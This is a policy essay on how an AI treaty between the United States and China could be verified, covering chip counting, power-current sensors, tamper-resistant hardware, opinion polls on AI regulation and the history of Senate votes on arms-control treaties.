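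Counting chips reveals much less. In Scher and Thiergart's version, inspectors record the chips at each declared site, or as they leave the factory, and cameras show whether anyone moves them afterwards. The inspectors have to enter the rooms where the chips are, but they see no code. Because each chip can perform only so many operations a second, the count sets an upper limit on how much training a country could do, but it does not show what the chips are doing. Governments could start counting now, but they might miss chips that nobody declared.

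Smuggling cases show how long undeclared chips can go unnoticed. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the business of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators pieced such cases together from shipping and payment records, months or years later. Fithian is more confident about paper trails, because companies record expensive chips when they make them, sell them and write them off against tax. But a government hiding its own chips would not hand over honest records.

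Inspectors could also check a chip's location without entering the building that houses it. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly how far away it was. A rival would learn only the chip's general location. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could make it appear to be somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* examines checks on location, buyers and use that governments could introduce in about a year. Accredited auditors would do some of the work. The paper is about American export controls, but its methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

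Managed access would suit data centres better if inspectors examined the wiring instead of the computation. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas answering a customer only requires sending out a short piece of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment while the host kept its code private. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But researchers are getting better at training across slow connections, which would make the limit less effective, and honest companies could not quickly switch these chips to permitted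 research.

Daley wants hosts to have the kind of control over inspection data that Vaynman recommends for sensors, so they can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such data in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" that the approach would work against a hostile state.

### Sensors and sealed hardware

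A sensor can reveal even less if it sends out only an alarm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing to a chip with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and Kimpson then tested it on training, including training disguised in five ways. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded stretches of training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

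The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at that frequency a site with 1,000 such monitors would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore most of them or ask for more access to investigate. A practical system would probably combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm.

The system also depends on an honest sample of permitted work. Kimpson found that an operator who trained a model while making the sample could hide training later without triggering any more alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the work themselves or watch the operator make the sample. Both would require some of the access that the sensor was meant to avoid.

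*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in permitted work. The only disguise that weakened detection was varying the amount of real work in each training step. Even then, over a long run, a statistical test caught most disguised runs within a day, which would be quick enough for a run that lasts months. These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought power use alone would probably not identify training that a state was trying to hide. But a state with months to prepare might find better disguises than the researchers tried.

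Other devices would enforce the rules as well as check compliance. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes tamper-resistant hardware that could, for instance, limit the size of training runs. Every party could examine the design, and the parties would have to change the rules together. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. After that, inspectors would mainly need to check for tampering.

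Each government would still have to believe that the hardware in its rival's data centres matched the published design. Baker and colleagues list checking this reliably as an unsolved research problem. A government might also fear that its rivals could use such a device to switch off its computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### A checking facility that both sides trust

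Sensors can show that chips are not training. An agreement that allowed some training would also need a way to check the operator's account of it. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, in which the operator keeps a registry of its chips' work and a verifier reruns some of that work in a data centre that both governments trust. Inspectors would never see the code if the data centre reported only whether the results matched. If they did match, the operator would add up the hours its chips had spent on the declared work and show that too few remained for a banned training run.

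The test-ban inspections proposed in 1963 were limited by their small number. This method allows many more checks, because repeating a short calculation is far easier than sending a team to drill for radioactive debris. If 1 per cent of an operator's records were false and the facility repeated the calculations for 300 records chosen at random, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

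The trusted data centre is the hard part, because it would have to receive code, data and sometimes weights. A spy who got into it could steal both countries' secrets, which would make it a better target than any single company. Scher and Thiergart call the facility "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure as another open problem.

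A government could also hide training inside work that looked ordinary. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a forum post, sets out how strict the checks would need to be if data centres may serve customers but not train models. At least one of three conditions would have to hold: the operator could account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, the system could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeating the outputs would cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

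### Moving inspections to the chip factories

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which three of them explained in Mint. It would shift much of the checking from AI laboratories to chip makers. Governments would stop production of chips that can train new models and allow only chips that run approved ones, some with a model's structure and weights built into their circuits. Older chips would gradually go out of use. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

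The chip supply chain is easier to watch than thousands of data centres. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Each machine travels in 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A limit on chip production would also prevent the problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*, because the stock of chips that can train models would stop growing.

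AI companies would have less to fear from inspectors under this plan, but chip makers would have more, because their production methods are also valuable secrets. China has been building its own chip industry to escape American controls, and it would have to open those factories to officials from countries that want to slow it down. The United States depends on foreign suppliers too, but they are in allied countries.

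The plan would still require inspections of data centres, at least at first, because governments would have to find the existing chips and make sure nobody trained new models on them until replacements arrived. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development, but argues that anyone trying to surpass today's best models would have to hide the work of a huge number of chips for months. He also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The Mint article acknowledges that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of the factories.

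Some of the objections have nothing to do with inspections. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, disagrees and wants a pause followed by an international deal. The hardwired pause answers the claim that a pause is infeasible, but it cannot persuade a government that wants to win the race. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the proposal with Fithian, says it assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing too.

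### How much doubt to accept

The methods that would reveal the least are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research first, so they would rely on physical access in the meantime. Inspectors could stay on site if nobody trusted the sensors, and they could look at some of the code if nobody trusted a checking facility. That may be technically sound, but governments would have to reveal more secrets to make up for the missing technology, which would make both conditions for a deal harder to meet.

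Baker and colleagues would rather combine several partial checks. Their six layers are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. The layers are meant to be largely independent. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, a government would escape all six about 1.6 per cent of the time, so no single check would need to be very intrusive.

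In practice the layers might fail together. A security service that could tamper with power meters could also frighten employees into silence. If only three of the six were independent, the government would escape detection one time in eight. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They consider the layers that rely on people the most ready for use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews would also put foreign officials in a room with the engineers who know the training methods.

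Panda, who works on nuclear weapons policy, and James McKeon think that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI. They advise governments against worst-case thinking, but admit that this advice gets harder to follow as the stakes rise and that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. A government that tried to rule out every hidden message in a data centre's output would have to demand something close to Whole-Lab Inspection, which its rival would refuse.

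One way to apply the advice is to start, as Fithian does, by asking how large a violation would have to be to matter. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips for months, inspectors can ignore small sites and tolerate some doubt about the large ones. If better methods cut the requirement to 5,000 chips, inspectors would have to check smaller sites and tolerate less doubt about large ones. An agreement could therefore start with light checks and specify in advance what would trigger stricter ones, though each side would have to trust the other to accept the change when the time came.

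Panda and McKeon also urge technical experts to start work before governments are ready to negotiate, and they propose an exchange between specialists in nuclear and AI verification. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. He thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process, and suggests short rounds of testing in which agencies, companies and independent scientists find out what each method can detect, how quickly, and what confidential information it exposes. The tests could begin as separate national exercises, so neither government would have to let the other's officials in.

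## What the public and experts think of inspecting AI programmes

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and most want their government to regulate it. But there appears to be no English-language poll on whether Americans or Chinese people would let foreign officials inspect their country's data centres. The closest poll questions are about treaties, international regulation and trust in China.

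### Concern about speed

In autumn 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four per cent called it "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast".

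In February the figure had been almost the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February said "too quickly", 19 per cent "at about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly". But another 16 per cent were not sure, while almost nobody was undecided in the AP-NORC poll. Among people with an opinion, the share worried about speed was 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in the autumn. Concern may therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on what the undecided people would have said if pressed.

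Polls also differ on the gap between the parties. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans may have become less worried by the autumn, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

A government cannot tell from these answers what to do. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. An inspector who counts chips might help to keep AI under control but would not protect Theusch's job.

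### Rules, treaties and competition with China

Support for domestic rules is strong. In March 2026, 74 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, giving them briefings and arguments before asking for their views. Its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 78 per cent wanted the government to be able to audit AI programs that make important decisions about people. Those auditors would be American officials or contractors working under American law.

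The same survey included a question on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Seventy-four per cent wanted the United States to work for such a treaty and for an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Republicans and Democrats supported it almost equally. Before they answered, respondents read that American restraint might give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons, and a majority found that argument convincing. Most of them supported the treaty anyway, which suggests that voters do not always reject an agreement because other countries might not show the same restraint. But the question did not cover whether the agency could send inspectors to American laboratories or bases.

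The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The resulting report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. International scientific organisations were among the respondents' top choices to make decisions about the technology. The institute has an interest in such results, but other pollsters have also found large majorities for caution.

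Support for caution depends on what respondents think they would give up for it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* [86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies], an Egyptian news report, describes a Quinnipiac poll from autumn 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked a similar question in 2024 or earlier.

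| Poll | What respondents weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in Balara | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 chose careful development |
| Quinnipiac, in El Balad | Safety, or staying ahead in innovation | 81% put safety first |
| Politico, in Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind | Respondents split |
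| America's New Majority Project | Developing AI as quickly as possible, before and after considering a Chinese lead | Support rose 14 points to 33% |

Few people will reject "careful" development, even when the alternative mentions China. The Politico question was harder because respondents had to accept that the United States might fall behind. They were divided, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

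Many people also want to slow or pause AI development while competing with China, and these aims may conflict. In the autumn Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent wanted to slow the development of powerful AI, 30 per cent wanted to pause it, and 69 per cent said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China. At least 46 per cent of respondents therefore held both views. A treaty that slowed both countries equally might satisfy them, but only if they believed that China was complying. Inspections could provide evidence of compliance, but the United States would have to accept Chinese inspections in return.

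### What polls suggest about foreign inspectors

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025. The survey asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor their safety. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent gave a score of 6 or more, and 48 per cent gave a 10. The question's examples of a responsible entity were the American government and a non-profit organisation, so few respondents probably had oversight by Chinese officials in mind.

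The RAND researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among those who chose a kind of organisation, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. For each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "None of the above" were about 23 per cent higher, and their odds of choosing a foreign government were about 31 per cent lower.

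This difference suggests that voters might accept inspectors from an international agency more readily than inspectors from the Chinese government. The 2025 draft US–Chinese agreement would use both countries' officials, so it might be harder to defend in public than a treaty that relied on an agency. But the RAND question was about running AI systems, which is a much larger power than inspecting them, and someone who would never let a foreign government run an American model might still let its officials count chips.

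The best evidence on Chinese opinion comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

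Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans showed no clear preference. International rules are therefore least popular in the two countries whose agreement matters most. The Chinese answers may partly reflect caution about disagreeing with the government in a survey. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another reason. China and the United States lead in AI, and people's preferences may follow their country's competitive position.

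People who prefer national regulation could still accept inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept control of their own armed forces while admitting the other's inspectors. People who support international rules, meanwhile, may be imagining common safety standards that each country enforces itself, without foreign inspectors.

Other poll questions suggest that many Americans would probably resist inspections. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that two-thirds of likely voters wanted to keep powerful AI away from American adversaries. The institute campaigns for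 AI regulation, and the question was about technology exports, but voters who hold that view might oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres for the same reason.

Some voters who expect China to cheat may reject any agreement, while others may accept one only if American inspectors can visit Chinese sites. The polls do not separate these groups.

A better poll would ask four groups different versions of the question. The first could be asked about international inspectors visiting American data centres, and the second about Chinese officials doing the same job. The third could also be told that American officials would have equal access in China, and the fourth could also be told that inspectors might miss small hidden sites. With 2,000 respondents divided equally, a difference of more than about six percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance,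 which is precise enough to show whether reciprocity or the fear of cheating matters much.

### Specialists and company leaders

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the security risks of AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The specialists included former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, data centre builders, constitutional lawyers and experts on export controls. The pair also spoke to dozens of congressional offices.

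Harris and Harris meant their interviews to show how the United States could build superintelligence before China and keep it secure. They relied heavily on people they already knew in AI companies and security agencies rather than a random sample, and their list of interviewees' professions does not include arms control negotiators. Their work is therefore good evidence of what worries security specialists, but not of how many experts think a US–Chinese treaty is possible.

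Their most relevant evidence comes from a November 2024 tour of an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. One soldier judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site, which was worth about $2 billion. The head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The visit supports the fear that trained inspectors could find weak points that satellites cannot see. But another soldier said that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive forms of the attack, so a host could reduce this risk before inspectors arrived.

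Harris and Harris also claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, an official Chinese visit would reveal less than it would at a secure site. But they recommend much stricter security. One standard they discuss would put model weights on an isolated network and sharply limit outside connections. A company that had just adopted such measures would be reluctant to let Chinese officials attach monitoring equipment.

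Some specialists reject an AI treaty because they expect China to break it. An essay published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It says American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations ignored it. This is a reasonable warning about an agreement that relies on each country to police itself, but it is weaker against one with inspections, which are meant to avoid relying on the other country's courts. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but it destroyed its medium-range missiles while American inspectors watched.

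AI researchers may trust international bodies more than the public does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared surveys of both groups on a four-point scale of trust. Researchers gave the UN an average score of 1.74 for managing AI in the public interest, and the American public gave it 1.06. The comparison is old, and researchers who trust the UN to shape AI policy might still not want its inspectors in their own laboratories.

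Company leaders have moved closer to the public's view of how fast AI should develop. According to the Los Angeles Times, leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Dario Amodei did so in September. Their support could make a treaty easier to ratify, because they could tell senators that its limits were workable. But a company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to show a competitor its training methods. The leaders' support also might not persuade voters, since 74 per cent of respondents in the autumn Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

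### How far opinion binds governments

President Trump has resisted slowing AI although most Americans think it is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Politicians lose little by ignoring majority opinion on an issue when people neither base their votes on it nor think the other party would handle it better.

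Earlier treaties suggest that organised groups, such as intelligence agencies and drug companies, influence the details of inspection more than the public does. Few voters followed the arguments over shrouding equipment or exporting samples, and most are unlikely to follow one over power meters on AI chips. A well-organised minority could still block a treaty that needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

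Public opinion may have more force when the issue is local. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that Americans' views on regulating AI hardly changed between March and the summer of 2026, while opposition to a data centre in their own area rose by 12 points. Data centres also became an issue in major races before the midterm elections. People who dislike a local data centre may not mind foreigners inspecting it, but they may object if the government tries to build more to replace computing power shut down elsewhere under a treaty.

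Views on regulation also look easy to influence. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the questionnaire from the Maryland survey, 83 per cent of respondents found the first argument for government testing convincing and 60 per cent found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43 per cent found both convincing. Political leaders could probably sway many of these people by describing inspections either as a way to catch Chinese cheating or as a way to let in Chinese spies.

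Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so public opinion limits them less directly. Lundgren and Tallberg found a public preference for national regulation, which gives these leaders no popular reason to offer inspectors access but would not prevent them from doing so.

A serious incident could change opinion quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg cite nuclear energy as a technology where memorable events have strongly affected attitudes to regulation. Measuring such a change for AI requires asking the same question repeatedly, before and after the event. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a poll designed to do this. Over 82 weeks, average support among Americans never fell below the middle of the poll's seven-point scale. The series shows steady support before the end of 2024, but the 2026 polls use different questions, so they cannot show clearly how that summer's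 AI incidents affected opinion.

The effect on inspections would depend on the kind of incident. If an American company lost control of a model, voters might first demand American inspectors. A similar accident in China could increase support for sending inspectors there and accepting Chinese visits in return. But if Chinese spies stole an American model, voters would probably become less willing to let Chinese officials near American machines, even though American officials would have more reason to want checks in China.

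Public alarm may also fade before governments can use it, since a treaty can take years to negotiate, as the INF Treaty did. Daley recommends testing inspection methods early, which would let governments propose specific checks while voters were still paying attention.

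## Stronger checks against the chance of ratification

An American president who signed an AI treaty with China would need the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. Weak inspections would lose the votes of senators who expect China to cheat, while strong inspections would lose others because intelligence agencies and AI companies would warn the Senate about what Chinese officials might see. The Chinese government would have the same argument with its own army and security services, though mostly out of public view.

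### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this kind of negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the agreements that could win approval in a given country. Two governments can conclude an agreement only if it lies in both win-sets.

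Requiring a larger majority makes a win-set smaller. Suppose that 12 of 100 senators would reject any AI treaty with China, another 25 would reject weak inspections and another 23 would reject strong ones. A treaty with weak inspections would face 37 votes against it, and one with strong inspections would face 35. Either would fail, because 34 votes are enough to defeat a treaty. A compromise that lost half of each of the last two groups would also fail, with 36 against. If treaties needed only a simple majority, all three versions would pass.

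A small win-set can help a negotiator. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal treaties in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians that any text had to satisfy at least 67 senators. American negotiators could use the same argument to demand more access to Chinese data centres, and Chinese negotiators could reply that their generals would never allow it. If both are telling the truth, the win-sets may not overlap.

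Putnam also distinguishes a government that breaks its word by choice from one that cannot deliver what it promised. The United States has signed several arms treaties that the Senate did not approve. China therefore has reason to hold back its concessions until the Senate has voted, even if it trusts the president.

Approval need not be democratic or formal. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in ratifying the London naval treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the Chinese army, two security ministries and several regulators among the bodies with a stake in AI talks with the United States. It predicts that the first year or two of talks will produce something other than a single arms control treaty.

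Foreign demands can also help one side of a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted these policies but would probably have lost without the summit. American senators who want mandatory safety tests for AI might gain in the same way from a Chinese offer to require them too.

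### Six treaties in the Senate

The table compares six treaties for which senators debated verification. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) gives the outcomes for all but the chemical weapons treaty.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Inspections | Argument about verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 80–19 | None | The United States could already detect the banned tests |
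| SALT II, signed 1979 | Never voted on | None; satellites, and rules against concealment | The Iranian revolution had closed American stations that monitored Soviet missile tests |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | Visits to listed bases and a watch on one factory in each country | Critics suspected hidden missiles; supporters said any missile found would prove a violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | Routine and challenge inspections | Small stocks could escape; supporters said inspections would still make cheating harder |
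| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | 48–51 | A global sensor network, and visits if 30 of 51 council members agreed | Very small tests might escape |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | Up to 18 a year | Critics wanted more visits; supporters said there had been none since START expired |

Senate votes for nuclear test treaties did not rise steadily with the strength of the inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had none and won 80 votes in 1963, while the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had far more and won 48 in 1999. Stronger checks may have helped the two treaties of the 1970s that limited underground explosions. The Senate approved both by 98–0 in 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had added on-site measurements, but the Cold War was also ending by then.

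The president's party seems to have mattered more. Among Republicans who voted, 91 per cent supported Reagan's INF Treaty, 32 per cent Obama's New START and 7 per cent Clinton's test ban. Kreps and her co-authors explain this with a model of trust. A president who would like to cut weapons anyway might sign a treaty even if the other side planned to cheat, so senators learn little from the signature. They can infer more when a president who dislikes such cuts signs.

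A president with a dovish reputation therefore needs the support of a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. In return, the president usually promises more military spending in areas the treaty does not limit, which Kreps and colleagues call a ratification premium. The endorsement still influences other senators because they can see what the president promised, and a hawk would demand more to support a dangerous treaty. Obama won approval for New START by promising a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. Carter was close to a similar bargain over SALT II before a series of crises, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, made the premium too high.

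The concessions needed to win ratification could be harder to make for an AI treaty. Carter and Obama could offer senators spending on weapons that their arms control treaties did not limit. Senators worried about China would probably ask for more military computing or a broad national security exclusion, and either could make the limits on AI less useful to China.

### From adequate to effective verification

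In the 1970s American officials promised the Senate "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, explained in 1979 that this meant being able to identify cheating on a scale that posed a significant military risk, in time to respond, rather than catching every violation.

Reagan's officials thought this standard had been too lenient and replaced it with "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators in 1988 that this meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. His test was hardly stricter on paper than Brown's, but in practice the Reagan administration wanted inspectors where Carter's had relied on satellites. Yet it judged the INF Treaty effectively verifiable even after dropping its demand to inspect undeclared sites.

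In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker made the standard more demanding, telling the Senate that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The Obama administration used both Nitze's and Baker's definitions when it defended New START.

For AI, the two standards could require very different inspections. Under the adequate standard, satellites and visits to the largest data centres might be enough, as long as dangerous training runs need too many chips to hide. Baker's test would also cover a company that repeatedly trained models slightly above the cap, or a ministry that left a few thousand chips off the register. To detect these violations, inspectors would have to examine many more sites and records, and would learn more secrets. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, warn that domestic pressure for more transparency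 than compliance requires can undermine an agreement.

### The 1999 defeat

President Clinton signed the comprehensive test ban treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the administration submitted agreements on missile defence and climate change, which he opposed. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings, and one of them, Byron Dorgan, later threatened to hold up other business. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, surprised the Democrats by offering a vote within weeks. They accepted on 1 October without knowing that Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had already gathered enough opponents to defeat the treaty.

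The Senate held about a week of hearings. On 3 October the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The directors of the three American weapons laboratories testified that computer simulations and laboratory experiments might keep old warheads reliable without testing, but they could not guarantee it. Six former defence secretaries opposed the treaty, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and four of his predecessors supported it.

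Clinton asked for a postponement once it was clear that he would lose, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter supporting one. Cancelling the vote required unanimous consent, which a few conservatives refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51. Four Republicans voted for it, and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voted "present".

Doubts about verification lost the treaty some support. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had backed most earlier arms control treaties, doubted that the monitoring and enforcement would stop other countries from testing. He also worried about the reliability of American warheads, and perfect monitoring would not have answered that concern because the treaty would still have stopped American laboratories from testing.

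The 1997 vote on chemical weapons is a useful comparison with the 1999 vote on the test ban, because Republicans held 55 Senate seats both times. The CIA's director had told senators in 1994 that he could not be highly confident of detecting small-scale chemical cheating. Before approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, senators removed a proposed condition requiring the president to certify first that it was effectively verifiable, and 29 Republicans then voted for it. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so it gave up little militarily by joining, whereas the test ban affected the nuclear weapons on which its defence relied. Clinton had also spent months bargaining with Republican leaders over chemical weapons, but the sudden vote in 1999 left no time for that.

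The postponement letter is further evidence, since at least 14 of its signatories did not vote for the treaty. Some senators evidently did not want to approve the test ban or be seen killing it. Better monitoring did not revive the treaty either. In 2002 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a country could not be confident of hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons, but no president has since brought the treaty to a vote. Verification gave opponents one of their best arguments, but it probably does not explain why Clinton fell 19 votes short.

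### Trading detection for approval

The strictest inspections can be the wrong ones to propose. In an invented example, three inspection designs would detect a violation with probabilities of 30, 70 and 95 per cent, and would win approval in both countries with probabilities of 60, 50 and 10 per cent. The chance that a treaty exists and detects the violation is the product of the two probabilities, which is 18, 35 and 9.5 per cent respectively.

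| Design | Detects a violation | Wins approval in both countries | Treaty exists and detects | Treaty exists and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 60% | 18% | 42% |
| Medium | 70% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

The medium design does best, although it is neither the easiest to approve nor the most reliable. The 60 per cent chance of approval assumed for the light design may be too high, because senators who fear cheating might reject it. At 30 per cent, it would do slightly worse than the strict design.

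This calculation assumes that a violation occurs, so it leaves out deterrence. If a government would cheat only when its chance of being caught was below 60 per cent, both the medium and strict designs would prevent the violation. The medium design would then be far better, because it is five times as likely to be approved.

The calculation also leaves out the harm of false assurance. A country that trusts a treaty may slow its own work while its rival secretly continues, which could be worse than having no treaty. Suppose detecting a violation is worth one point, missing one under a treaty is worth −h points, and having no treaty is worth zero. The light design is then worth 0.18 − 0.42h, which is worse than no treaty once h exceeds about 0.43. The medium design is worth 0.35 − 0.15h and the strict one 0.095 − 0.005h, so the strict design is best once h exceeds about 1.8. Two senators who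 agree on every probability could therefore disagree about the treaty because one thinks a missed violation would be much more harmful.

### Routes around the Senate

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told the podcaster Shapira that a US–Chinese treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Presidents can make agreements in other ways, and Kreps and her co-authors expect political polarisation to make those alternatives more attractive, especially to Democrats.

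Congress can approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, as it did with the SALT I limits on missile launchers in 1972. The Senate voted 88–2 and the House 329–7. Such a law needs a majority in both houses and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The same law could require American companies to admit inspectors.

A US president can conclude some agreements without any vote. But a 1961 law bars the government from committing to limit American armaments except by treaty or legislation, and it is unclear whether a cap on commercial AI training would count as such a limit. An agreement made by the president alone also could not override a company's right to demand a warrant. Such an agreement would be better suited to exchanging data or opening government computers to inspection.

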